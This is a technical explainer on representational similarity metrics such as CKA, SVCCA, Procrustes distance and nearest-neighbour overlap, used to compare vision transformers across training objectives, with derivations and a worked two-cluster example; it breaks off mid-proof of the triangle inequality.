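# Representational similarity metrics for comparing vision transformers across training objectives

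## Vision transformers, their training objectives and what is compared

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and updates all the vectors together through a stack of blocks. The same architecture can learn from human labels, from captions or from images alone. A representational similarity metric scores how similar two networks' activations are on the same images. Researchers use these metrics to study how much a ViT's internal computation depends on its training objective, the quantity that training optimises. Most use centered kernel alignment (CKA). The main alternatives are SVCCA, Procrustes distance and the overlap between nearest neighbours.

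Similarity scores are hard to interpret, even though they are easy to compute. A high score means that two networks arrange a set of images similarly, by the chosen metric's definition. The networks may still compute that arrangement differently, and the score depends on which tokens, layers and images are used.

### The architecture

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT as an image classifier. Comparisons between objectives usually use the paper's base model with 16-pixel patches, ViT-B/16.

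A colour image 224 pixels square gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector of 768 entries, the width of the network, and this vector is a patch token. The network then puts one more learned vector at the front, the CLS token (for "class"), which belongs to no patch and often serves as the summary of the whole image. Position embeddings, added to the tokens, mark where each patch came from. The resulting 197 tokens pass through 12 blocks, each of which performs two steps:

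$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN is layer normalisation, which gives every token's entries the same mean and spread, then applies a learned rescaling. MSA is multi-head self-attention. Each of its 12 heads computes a query, a key and a value from every token. For each token, the head returns an average of the values, weighted by how well their keys match that token's query. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. The MLP, a two-layer network with 3,072 hidden units, works on each token separately. The whole model has 86 million parameters.

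Both steps add their result to the token's current vector, which a skip connection carries forward. After block 12, the token's vector is therefore its starting vector plus 24 updates. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

### What each objective rewards

In supervised training, a small classifier (a "head") takes the CLS token from the last block as input, and the loss is lower when the classifier gives the correct label a higher probability. A common choice of supervised model is a ViT trained first on ImageNet-21k (14 million images in 21,000 classes) and then on ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images in 1,000 classes). Another is DeiT III, which *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses as its supervised model.

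Contrastive training replaces the label with a matching task. Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, presented the standard example, MoCo-v3. It takes two random crops of each image, alters their colours and sharpness, and passes them through two encoders, the second of which is a slow moving average of the first. The loss for an output *q* is

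$$\ell(q) = \log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j} e^{(q\cdot k^-_j \,-\, q\cdot k^+)/\tau}\Bigr)$$

where $k^+$ is the other crop's output, each $k^-_j$ (a "negative") comes from a different image in the batch, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates near matches from far ones. The loss falls when *q* lies closer to its partner than to the negatives. CLIP applies the same idea to images and text: an image encoder and a text encoder train together so that each picture matches its own caption among the 32,768 pairs in a batch.

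Self-distillation does not use negative examples. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, in which a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher whose weights are a moving average of the student's own. The teacher receives two large crops of an image and the student receives those plus several small ones, so the student must predict the teacher's output for most of the scene from a small part of it. Both networks could satisfy this loss by giving every image the same output. DINO prevents this collapse by subtracting a running mean from the teacher's output, which stops one dimension from dominating, and by sharpening the result, which stops the output from becoming uniform across dimensions.

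Its successor, *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), adds a second loss on patch tokens. The student receives an image with some patches hidden and is trained to match the teacher's outputs at those positions, which the teacher computes from the full image. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) summarizes the method as CLS alignment plus masked refinement of patches. When Oquab and colleagues removed the patch loss, the score on a linear segmentation test of the patch tokens fell from 47.1 to 44.2 on the ADE-20k dataset, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 85.3%. The next version, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), keeps both losses and adds a third, Gram anchoring, which holds the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier checkpoint.

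In masked training, the network learns to predict hidden parts of an image. The masked autoencoder (MAE) hides 75% of the patches, runs the encoder on the remaining 49 or so, and uses a separate decoder to reconstruct the pixels. The decoder is discarded after training. BEiT hides about 40% of the patches, in adjacent groups, and predicts a code for each from a fixed visual vocabulary. It has no separate decoder, so its own last blocks must do the decoding. The last layer therefore has a different role in the two models, as Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) point out in *Teaching Matters*, a comparison of six training methods.

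These are the best-known models from a larger group. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026), for example, covers 24 self-supervised models from 11 families. The table lists the training images and where each loss acts.

| Model | Objective | Training images | Where the loss acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | supervised | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | CLS token |
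| CLIP | contrastive, with text | 400 million captioned images | CLS token |
| MoCo-v3 | contrastive | ImageNet-1k | CLS token |
| DINO | self-distilled | ImageNet-1k | CLS token |
| DINOv2 | self-distilled, with a masked term | 142 million curated images | CLS and patch tokens |
| DINOv3 | the same, plus Gram anchoring | 1.7 billion curated images and public datasets | CLS and patch tokens |
| MAE | masked | ImageNet-1k | output of a separate decoder |
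| BEiT | masked | ImageNet-1k | patch tokens at masked positions |

Only four of the eight share a training set, so a comparison that includes CLIP or DINOv2 varies the data along with the objective. DINOv2 also uses 14-pixel patches, which gives 256 patch tokens for a 224-pixel image. Oquab and colleagues distilled its smaller versions from a model with 1.1 billion parameters and turned masking off for that stage, so the released DINOv2 ViT-B was never itself trained on masked patches. DINOv3 returns to 16-pixel patches but encodes position differently, and its smaller ViTs are distilled from a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

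### A warning about names

Papers classify these models in conflicting ways. Walmer and colleagues group DINO with MoCo-v3 as "contrastive" and put CLIP with the supervised models because they treat captions as a form of label. Caron and colleagues state that DINO has no contrastive loss, and both *DINO-QPM* (2026) and the comparison table in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) also place it outside the contrastive group. *Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) uses "joint-embedding" for any method that makes two views of one image agree, which includes both DINO and MoCo-v3. *A Study on Self-Supervised Pretraining for Vision Problems in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2024) counts MoCo-v3 in two families because it combines a contrastive loss with a moving-average teacher.

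Walmer and colleagues report that the contrastive models resemble each other, but their evidence is one pair of models, and only one of the two has a contrastive loss. The result is more safely described as a similarity between joint-embedding models.

### From a layer to a matrix

To compare layers from two networks, a researcher feeds the same *n* probe images to both networks and records one vector per image from each layer. The vectors from the first network form the rows of the representation matrix *X*, which has *n* rows and *d* columns, one per feature. The vectors from the second network form a matrix *Y*, which lists the images in the same order but may have a different number of columns.

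A ViT that divides an image into 196 patches produces 197 vectors at every layer, one for each patch and one for the CLS token. To compare two networks, the researcher must choose how to turn these vectors into rows of a matrix. Using only the CLS token gives each image a row with 768 columns. Averaging the patch tokens also gives 768 columns but discards spatial information, while concatenating them gives 150,528. A fourth option treats every patch as a separate row, but it requires both networks to divide the image along the same grid, so DINO's 196 patches can't be matched directly with DINOv2's 256. Some models also have register tokens, which don't correspond to any patch and which the researcher normally leaves out.

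The choice between CLS and patch tokens can reverse a finding. Walmer and colleagues found that the last-layer CLS tokens of similarly trained models usually resemble each other, yet the patch tokens of their supervised model and CLIP had little in common. They suggest that this is because the loss in both models acts only on the CLS token. This is plausible, since such a loss does not use the final block's patch tokens. But the same is true of DINO and MoCo-v3, whose final patch tokens were highly similar, so the explanation cannot be complete. MAE has the opposite problem, because its CLS token has no loss of its own.

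The point of measurement within a block also matters. One can record the residual stream after the block, the output of a normalisation step, the output of attention alone, or the 3,072 hidden units of the MLP. Shekhar and colleagues compared MoCo-v3 with MAE at several of these points and found much lower CKA at the attention and normalisation layers than at the fully connected ones. Walmer and colleagues took their layer-by-layer plots from normalisation layers because the raw residual stream can contain patch tokens with extreme norms. One can also measure after the last block, where MoCo-v3 and DINO add an extra head and compute their losses on its output. Users discard this head, so most studies compare features from a few layers before the loss is applied.

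A similarity score also depends on the set of images used to compare the networks. Walmer and colleagues used 5,000 images, 100 from each of 50 ImageNet categories. If most of the variation in such a set is between categories, two networks can score high because they separate the categories in the same way, even if they arrange the images within each category quite differently.

### Why columns do not match, and what to compare instead

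Two representations can't be compared by correlating column 1 of *X* with column 1 of *Y*, and so on, because the numbering of features is arbitrary. Shuffling the hidden units of an MLP, along with the matching weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, and nothing makes two training runs settle on the same order. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) also note in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* that information tends to spread over many features. A feature in *X* may therefore have no single counterpart in *Y*.

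Suppose one network with two features maps three images to (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −1), and a second network maps them to (0, 2), (−1, 0) and (1, −2). The second set of points is the first rotated by 90 degrees, so every distance and angle between images is the same. Yet the networks' first features correlate at −0.5 and their second features at 0.5, which suggests two rather different representations.

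The Gram matrix captures this. It is the *n*-by-*n* table $K = XX^\top$, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the inner product of images *i* and *j*. In the example both networks have the same one:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & -4\\ 0 & 1 & -1\\ -4 & -1 & 5\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $X$ by any rotation or reflection $Q$ leaves $XX^\top$ unchanged, since $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. Shuffling the columns of $X$ is a special case. DINOv3's Gram anchoring uses the same fact, with the patches of a single image as the rows. The patch features may change during training as long as their similarities to each other stay the same.

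Researchers usually centre the data before building the Gram matrix by subtracting each column's mean. Otherwise, an offset shared by all images would inflate every inner product without distinguishing the images. In matrix form, $X_c = HX$ with $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, and the centred Gram matrix is $HKH$.

The same centred data give a *d*-by-*d* covariance matrix, $X_c^\top X_c/(n-1)$, which describes how the features vary together. Its eigenvectors are the principal components, the directions in activation space along which the images vary, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. The centred Gram matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues, multiplied by *n* − 1. A direction that carries most of a layer's variance therefore dominates the Gram matrix and any score that compares whole Gram matrices.

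A similarity score is invariant to a change in a representation if the change leaves the score the same. CKA is invariant to rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling. Some other scores are also invariant to any invertible linear map, including one that stretches a low-variance direction until its variance matches that of the strongest direction. Which invariance is appropriate depends on the question. A linear classifier trained on the features could undo such a stretch, so it may be right to disregard the stretch when comparing what information is present. But a nearest-neighbour search would return different images after the stretch, so it should count as a difference when distances matter.

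### How to read a heatmap

Studies usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and show the scores as a coloured grid, with depth along both axes. When a network is compared with itself, the diagonal is always 1 because each layer is matched with itself, so only the off-diagonal scores are informative. Square blocks of high similarity indicate stages within which the representation changes little. An X shape means that late layers resemble early layers more than they resemble middle layers, a pattern that Walmer and colleagues saw in BEiT.

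In a heatmap comparing two networks, the diagonal has no guaranteed value. It is bright if layers at equal depth correspond, while a bright band off the diagonal means that one network reaches a similar representation earlier. Raghu and colleagues found such a band when they compared ViTs with a ResNet, a convolutional network. The lower half of the ResNet's layers matched roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's. Fine stripes often come from the choice of measuring points. If the axis runs through normalisation, attention and MLP outputs in turn, the score can rise and fall within each block and produce a grid.

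Skip connections account for much of the high similarity between layers at different depths of a ViT, because each block only adds to the sum it receives. Raghu and colleagues tested this by training ViTs without the skip connections in a single block. The layers before that block then showed very little similarity to the layers after it, and performance fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network.

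## How SVCCA, CKA, Procrustes and nearest-neighbour scores are computed

All the scores are computed from the same two representation matrices, but they differ in how much weight they give to the directions along which the images vary most. Two layers can therefore score almost 1 on one measure and almost 0 on another, even when both are computed correctly. Below, *X* and *Y* are centred representation matrices with *n* rows and $d_X$ and $d_Y$ columns, respectively, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

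An artificial example shows how much the scores can differ. Two models, each with three features, receive the same 1,000 images, 500 of animals and 500 of vehicles. In both models, the first feature is 10 for every animal and −10 for every vehicle, so its variance is 100. The second and third features have variances of 2 and 0.5 and are normally distributed within each group. They are unrelated to the first feature and to the other model's second and third features. The models therefore separate animals from vehicles in the same way but arrange the images within each group in unrelated ways. Each model's three features are uncorrelated, so they are also its three principal components. For simplicity, the calculations ignore the small correlations that unrelated features show by chance.

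### Canonical correlations, SVCCA and the projection-weighted mean

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of *X*'s features and the weighted sum of *Y*'s features that correlate most strongly across the images:

$$\rho_1=\max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\;Yb)$$

The second canonical correlation, $\rho_2$, is the highest correlation obtainable from sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and the series continues up to $p=\min(d_X,d_Y)$. All of these correlations can be computed directly. Whitening each matrix, for instance $\tilde X = X(X^\top X)^{-1/2}$, makes its columns uncorrelated and gives them unit length. The singular value decomposition then factors $\tilde X^\top\tilde Y$ into $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of unit length and $\Sigma$ is diagonal. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, called the singular values, are the canonical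 correlations. Papers usually report their mean, $\bar\rho=\frac1p\sum_i\rho_i$, although some average the squares.

In the example, the canonical correlations are 1, 0 and 0, so their mean is 0.33. The animal–vehicle split accounts for almost 98% of each model's variance but has only a third of the weight in the score.

Whitening removes every stretch and shear, so CCA is unaffected by any invertible linear map of either representation. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, considered this an advantage because networks apply such maps between layers. If *X* becomes *XA* and the next layer's weights *W* become $A^{-1}W$, the product is still *XW* and the network's output does not change. The argument is weaker for the residual stream of a ViT, because layer normalisation comes between the stream and the next linear map, and a general invertible map changes what the normalisation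 does.

Plain CCA gives no indication of which directions mattered in the original layer. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) therefore works in two steps:

1. For each layer, keep the largest principal components, as many as it takes to reach 99% of the variance, and discard the rest as noise.
2. Run CCA on what remains and average the correlations over the smaller of the two sets of components.

Raghu and colleagues supported SVCCA's first step, which discards low-variance directions, with an experiment on a 512-unit layer of an image classifier. Restricting the layer's output to 25 directions left accuracy almost unchanged, so most directions were unnecessary for the task. However, these were the 25 leading SVCCA directions, not the 25 with the most variance, so the result only indirectly supports discarding directions by variance.

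In the example, the first component accounts for 97.6% of the variance and the first two for 99.5%. With a 99% threshold, SVCCA keeps two components, whose correlations are 1 and 0, and the score is 0.5. A 97% threshold would keep one component and give a score of 1, while a 99.9% threshold would keep all three and give 0.33. The score can therefore depend heavily on the threshold. SVCCA also loses some of CCA's invariance, because an invertible map can change which components make up the 99% and so change the score.

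Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the cut with a weighted mean. They had compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had settled. They concluded that those directions were mostly noise and that a plain mean would underestimate similarity. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is

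$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|$$

where $h_i$ is the *i*-th canonical combination of *X*'s features, scaled to unit length, and $x_j$ is the *j*-th column of *X*. A combination that accounts for more of the original activations gets more weight. On synthetic data with a known shared part and a growing number of noise dimensions, the plain mean fell steeply, PWCCA stayed fairly stable, and SVCCA came in between.

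PWCCA gives between 0.77 and 0.83 in the example, depending on how the algorithm picks its last two directions, since all choices are equally uncorrelated. The weights come from *X* alone, so swapping *X* and *Y* can change the score. The weights are also sums of absolute values along individual features, so rotating *X* can change the score too. Squaring both the inner products and the correlations removes this dependence on rotation and turns the score into the $R^2$ of a linear regression, the share of *X*'s variance that a linear fit from *Y* explains. Here $R^2$ is 0.976.

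### The problem with ignoring every invertible map

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved that a score is useless for wide layers if it is invariant to every invertible linear map. The proof applies when *X* and *Y* each have at least as many features as images and both have rank *n*, meaning that no image's row is a weighted sum of the others.

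1. Add rows to *X* until it becomes a square, invertible matrix $X'$, and do the same with *Y* to obtain $Y'$.
2. Set $A=X'^{-1}Y'$. This matrix is invertible, and $XA=Y$.
3. A score *s* that ignores invertible maps must then satisfy $s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z)$ for every third representation *Z*.

When there are at least as many features as images, an invertible linear map can turn any full-rank representation into any other, so a metric that is invariant to such maps gives every pair the same score. For CCA that score is 1. Suppose there are two images and two features, and the first network places the images at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The matrix that maps them to the second network's positions is then the second network's representation matrix. Centring lowers the rank by one, so for *n* centred images the problem begins at *n* − 1 features.

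The CLS token of a ViT-B has 768 features, and a study can easily collect more images than that. Concatenating all the patch tokens gives 150,528 features, three times the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. CCA on such matrices would return 1 for practically any two networks, even if one were untrained. Chance correlations already inflate the score as the number of features approaches the number of images. SVCCA can avoid the problem if it needs far fewer components than images to reach its variance threshold.

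Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the amount of variance along a direction in activation space carries information. Variance affects gradient descent, which in a linear model converges first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks trained from different random starting points also develop similar large principal components. CCA ignores these differences in variance, so two networks that share only their large components get the same score as two that share only an equal number of small ones.

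The theorem is conclusive whenever there are more features than images. The argument about size is more a judgement about what should count as similar, so its strength depends on the question being studied.

A score that ignores rotations, reflections and the scale of each individual feature must also ignore every invertible linear map. By the singular value decomposition, any invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a separate rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation or reflection. A score that doesn't ignore every invertible map can still ignore rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling, which are the invariances of CKA.

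### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment treats the two centred Gram matrices, $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$, as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them. One multiplies the matrices entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the two Frobenius norms:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

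The two forms are equal. The first compares how similar each pair of images is in the two networks, and the second adds up the squared covariances between every feature of *X* and every feature of *Y*. The second needs less memory and computation when images outnumber features. For 5,000 images and 768 features, $Y^\top X$ has about 590,000 entries, while a Gram matrix has 25 million.

The linear CKA score is 1 if the Gram matrices are proportional and 0 if no feature of *X* covaries with any feature of *Y*. It can't be negative, since the numerator is a sum of squares. Rotation and reflection don't change the Gram matrices, and the denominator cancels any uniform rescaling.

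In the example only one covariance between the models is nonzero, the 100 shared by the two first features. CKA is therefore

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+2^2+0.5^2}=\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}004.25}\approx 0.9996$$

Complete disagreement in two of the three directions lowers the score by 0.0004. Kornblith and colleagues preferred CKA partly because it matched corresponding layers of separately trained convolutional networks far better than CCA did. Metrics that are sensitive to large shared directions do better on such a test, and that same sensitivity raises the score in this example.

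### Gaussian kernels and representational similarity analysis

The inner product is only one way to express how similar two images are. The numerator of CKA, divided by $(n-1)^2$, is an estimate of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence that accepts many similarity functions, or kernels. With the centring matrix *H* defined earlier, the general form is

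$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

The most common alternative to the linear kernel is the Gaussian or radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$k(x_i,x_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The RBF kernel is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the bandwidth $\sigma$. Pairs much farther apart than $\sigma$ all have values near 0, so the kernel doesn't distinguish between them. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between activations, and tested 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. This also keeps the score invariant to uniform rescaling, which a fixed $\sigma$ would not. They found that RBF and linear CKA agreed in most experiments and used the linear version by default.

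That agreement depends on the bandwidth. The median distance in the example is about 20, the gap between the two groups. With $\sigma$ at 0.4 times the median, RBF CKA is about 0.997, close to the linear score. With $\sigma$ at 0.05 times the median, or about 1, the kernel is sensitive to differences within each group and the score drops to about 0.39. An RBF score is therefore hard to interpret without its bandwidth.

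Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, is closely related to CKA. For each of two systems, the researcher makes a table of dissimilarities between all pairs of images and takes the entries on one side of the diagonal as a list, then correlates the two lists. The original version uses one minus the Pearson correlation as the dissimilarity and Spearman's rank correlation to compare the lists. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses Pearson correlation for both steps and cites a proof that RSA and linear CKA are equivalent when RSA is suitably centred. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) describes linear CKA as equivalent, under certain conditions, to RSA with a whitened dissimilarity table.

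Outside those conditions the two can differ a good deal. If the dissimilarity in the example is Euclidean distance, Pearson correlation between the lists gives about 0.99 and Spearman correlation about 0.75. Ranking removes the size of the gap between the groups, leaving only the higher ranks of pairs from different groups over pairs from the same group, with a random order inside each half. Wu and colleagues describe RSA as invariant to rotation, but Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that its invariances depend on the similarity functions chosen. Rotation leaves Euclidean distance unchanged but can change a correlation across features, because the correlation subtracts each image's average over the features, and rotation can change that average.

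### Procrustes distance

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis compares the representations directly, after rotating or reflecting one of them to fit the other as well as possible:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F$$

The best *Q* has an exact solution. Expanding the square gives

$$\|XQ-Y\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Y^\top XQ)$$

and only the last term depends on *Q*. Let $X^\top Y=U\Sigma V^\top$ be the singular value decomposition, with singular values $\sigma_i$. The trace then equals $\sum_i\sigma_i z_{ii}$, where $Z=U^\top QV$ is itself a rotation or reflection and so has no entry above 1. The sum is largest when *Z* is the identity matrix, which means $Q=UV^\top$. The distance is therefore

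$$d(X,Y)^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values.

This distance grows if the activations grow, so a network with larger activations looks farther away for that reason alone. The remedy is to divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm first. What remains is a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}$$

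In the example, $X^\top Y$ has one nonzero singular value, proportional to 100, and each squared norm is proportional to 100 + 2 + 0.5. The normalised Procrustes similarity is therefore 100/102.5, or 0.976. This is about 57 times as far below 1 as the CKA score, but it still suggests that the representations are nearly identical.

Zero columns can pad the narrower representation when the two layers differ in width, and the nuclear-norm formula works without padding. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) confirms that the distance keeps its mathematical properties in that case. It also holds that the distance can be obtained from Gram matrices alone, as Klabunde and colleagues point out by way of an equivalent measure from quantum information theory:

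$$\|X^\top Y\|_*=\mathrm{tr}\!\left[\left(K^{1/2}LK^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right]$$

CKA and Procrustes both use the information in the Gram matrices. CKA multiplies these matrices directly, while the Procrustes formula takes square roots, which reduces the influence of the directions with the largest variance.

Papers use the name Procrustes for several quantities. Some report the distance *d* and others report its square. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) contrasts the distance, which is sensitive to scale, with an angular version that is not. Wu and colleagues fit the rotation on part of the images and report the mean correlation between matched features on the rest. This score weights every feature equally, whatever its variance, so it is not comparable with the normalised similarity above.

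### How each score weights a direction

Principal components make the differences explicit. Let $u_i$ be the unit-length vector that lists the positions of the *n* images along the *i*-th component of *X*, and let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along that component. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same quantities for *Y*. The correlation between the two components is then $r_{ij}=\langle u_i,v_j\rangle$. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote CCA, in its mean-squared form, and linear CKA in these terms:

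$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac1p\sum_{i,j}r_{ij}^2,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,r_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

The same substitution in the normalised Procrustes similarity gives

$$\frac{\|M\|_*}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j}},\qquad M_{ij}=\sqrt{\lambda_i\mu_j}\;r_{ij}$$

The formulas simplify when both models have the same variances $\lambda_i$ and each component of *X* correlates only with its counterpart in *Y*, with strength $r_i$. CKA is then an average of the $r_i^2$ weighted by $\lambda_i^2$, Procrustes is an average of the $|r_i|$ weighted by $\lambda_i$, and mean CCA is an unweighted average of the $|r_i|$. The table shows each direction's share of the weight in each score for the two-cluster example.

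| Score | Direction 1 (variance 100) | Direction 2 (variance 2) | Direction 3 (variance 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.958% | 0.040% | 0.002% |
| Normalised Procrustes | 97.6% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| SVCCA, 99% cut | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Mean CCA | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A direction with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much in CKA, ten times as much in Procrustes and equally in CCA. If the two models shared the two small directions perfectly but had unrelated first directions, CKA would be 0.0004 and Procrustes 0.024, but mean CCA would be 0.67. Two models can therefore share most of their directions and still have a CKA near zero.

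Adding a ridge penalty $\kappa$ to CCA, as is done to stabilise regression, gives weightings between those of CCA and linear CKA. The penalty multiplies each component's contribution by $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)$. With $\kappa=0$ the result is ordinary CCA, and as $\kappa$ grows it approaches linear CKA, if normalised appropriately. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar path from CCA to Procrustes through partial whitening, since CCA amounts to a Procrustes fit on whitened data. No point on these paths is mathematically the correct one, and Kornblith and colleagues themselves suggest that other weightings may suit some questions better than CKA's.

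### Overlap of nearest neighbours

The mutual nearest-neighbour score (mKNN) depends only on which images are close together and discards most of the geometry. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) defines it as follows.

1. For each image *i*, find its *k* nearest neighbours among the other images in the first representation, and call this set $S_X(i)$.
2. Do the same in the second representation to get $S_Y(i)$.
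3. Count the images that appear in both sets and divide by *k*.
4. Average over all images.

$$\mathrm{mKNN}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|S_X(i)\cap S_Y(i)|}{k}$$

A score of 1 means that every image has the same *k* neighbours in both models, and 0 means that no image shares any neighbours between the two. Huh and colleagues used *k* = 10 and 1,000 images to compare vision models. The order of the neighbours does not affect the score. Some papers divide by the size of the union of the two sets instead of by *k*, which gives lower scores, such as 0.33 instead of 0.5 when the sets share half their members.

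Rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling leave the nearest-neighbour score unchanged, as does any other distortion that preserves each image's set of neighbours. For example, the animals and vehicles could be moved ten times farther apart without changing the score. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the score measures agreement on which images are neighbours but doesn't constrain the distances between them. Shifting all activations by a constant doesn't change Euclidean distances, but it can change the angles used in cosine similarity. Two studies using cosine similarity can therefore get different scores from the same activations if only one of them centres the data.

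In the example, an image's ten nearest neighbours always belong to its own group, because the groups lie 20 units apart and the spread within each is only one or two units. The second and third features alone determine which of the other 499 images in the group are nearest, and these features are unrelated across the models. Each neighbour in the first model therefore has a 10 in 499 chance of being a neighbour in the second, so the score is about 0.02. Two representations with nothing in common would score about 0.01.

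The score depends heavily on *k*. It is 0.2 at *k* = 100 and exactly 1 at *k* = 499, where each image's neighbours are all the other images in its group in both models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that mKNN approaches 1 as *k* approaches the size of the image set, whatever the representations. A single value of *k* thus describes agreement at one scale, and agreement at every *k* is a much stronger condition. If no two images are equally distant from a third, agreement at every *k* means that both models always agree on which of two images is closer to a given one, a result that *From Plato to Aristotle* reports from earlier work.

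Huh and colleagues chose mKNN after CKA showed only a very weak trend towards alignment among their models. They argue that CKA is too strict because a high score also requires models to agree on how dissimilar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. In the two-cluster example, however, mKNN is the stricter of the two. Which metric is stricter depends on where the representations differ, because CKA is more sensitive to differences in large distances and mKNN to differences in small ones.

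Centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA) combines CKA and mKNN. It restricts the sum in CKA's numerator to pairs of images that are near neighbours in both representations, and uses a matching normalisation. If the neighbourhood size *k* covers the whole image set, CKNNA equals ordinary CKA. Replacing each remaining product in the sum with 1 gives the mKNN count.

The table lists the results for the example. Every score is computed on centred data, so adding a constant to a feature does not change any of them.

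| Measure | Changes that leave the score as it was | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | any invertible linear map | 0.33 |
| SVCCA, 99% cut | rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | uniform rescaling | about 0.8 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | 0.9996 |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.4 of the median | rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | 0.997 |
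| RSA, Euclidean distance and Spearman | rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | 0.75 |
| Normalised Procrustes | rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | 0.976 |
| mKNN, *k* = 10 | rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling, and anything else that preserves the neighbour sets | 0.02 |

### From similarity to distance

Researchers who compare many models often want to cluster them or draw them on a map, which requires distances. A proper distance, or metric, obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from *X* to *Y* is never greater than the distance from *X* to *Z* plus the distance from *Z* to *Y*. Without this property, two models could both be close to a third but far from each other, and a cluster built around the third would mean little.

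Williams and colleagues proved that Procrustes distance meets this condition. Let $Q_1$ be the best rotation of *X* onto *Z*, and $Q_2$ the best rotation of *Z* onto *Y*. Performing one after the other is also a rotation. It may not be the best one from *X* to *Y*, but it can't do better than the best, so

$$d(X,Y)\le\|XQ_1Q_2-Y\|_F\le\|XQ_1Q_2-ZQ_2\|_F+\|ZQ_2-Y\|_F$$

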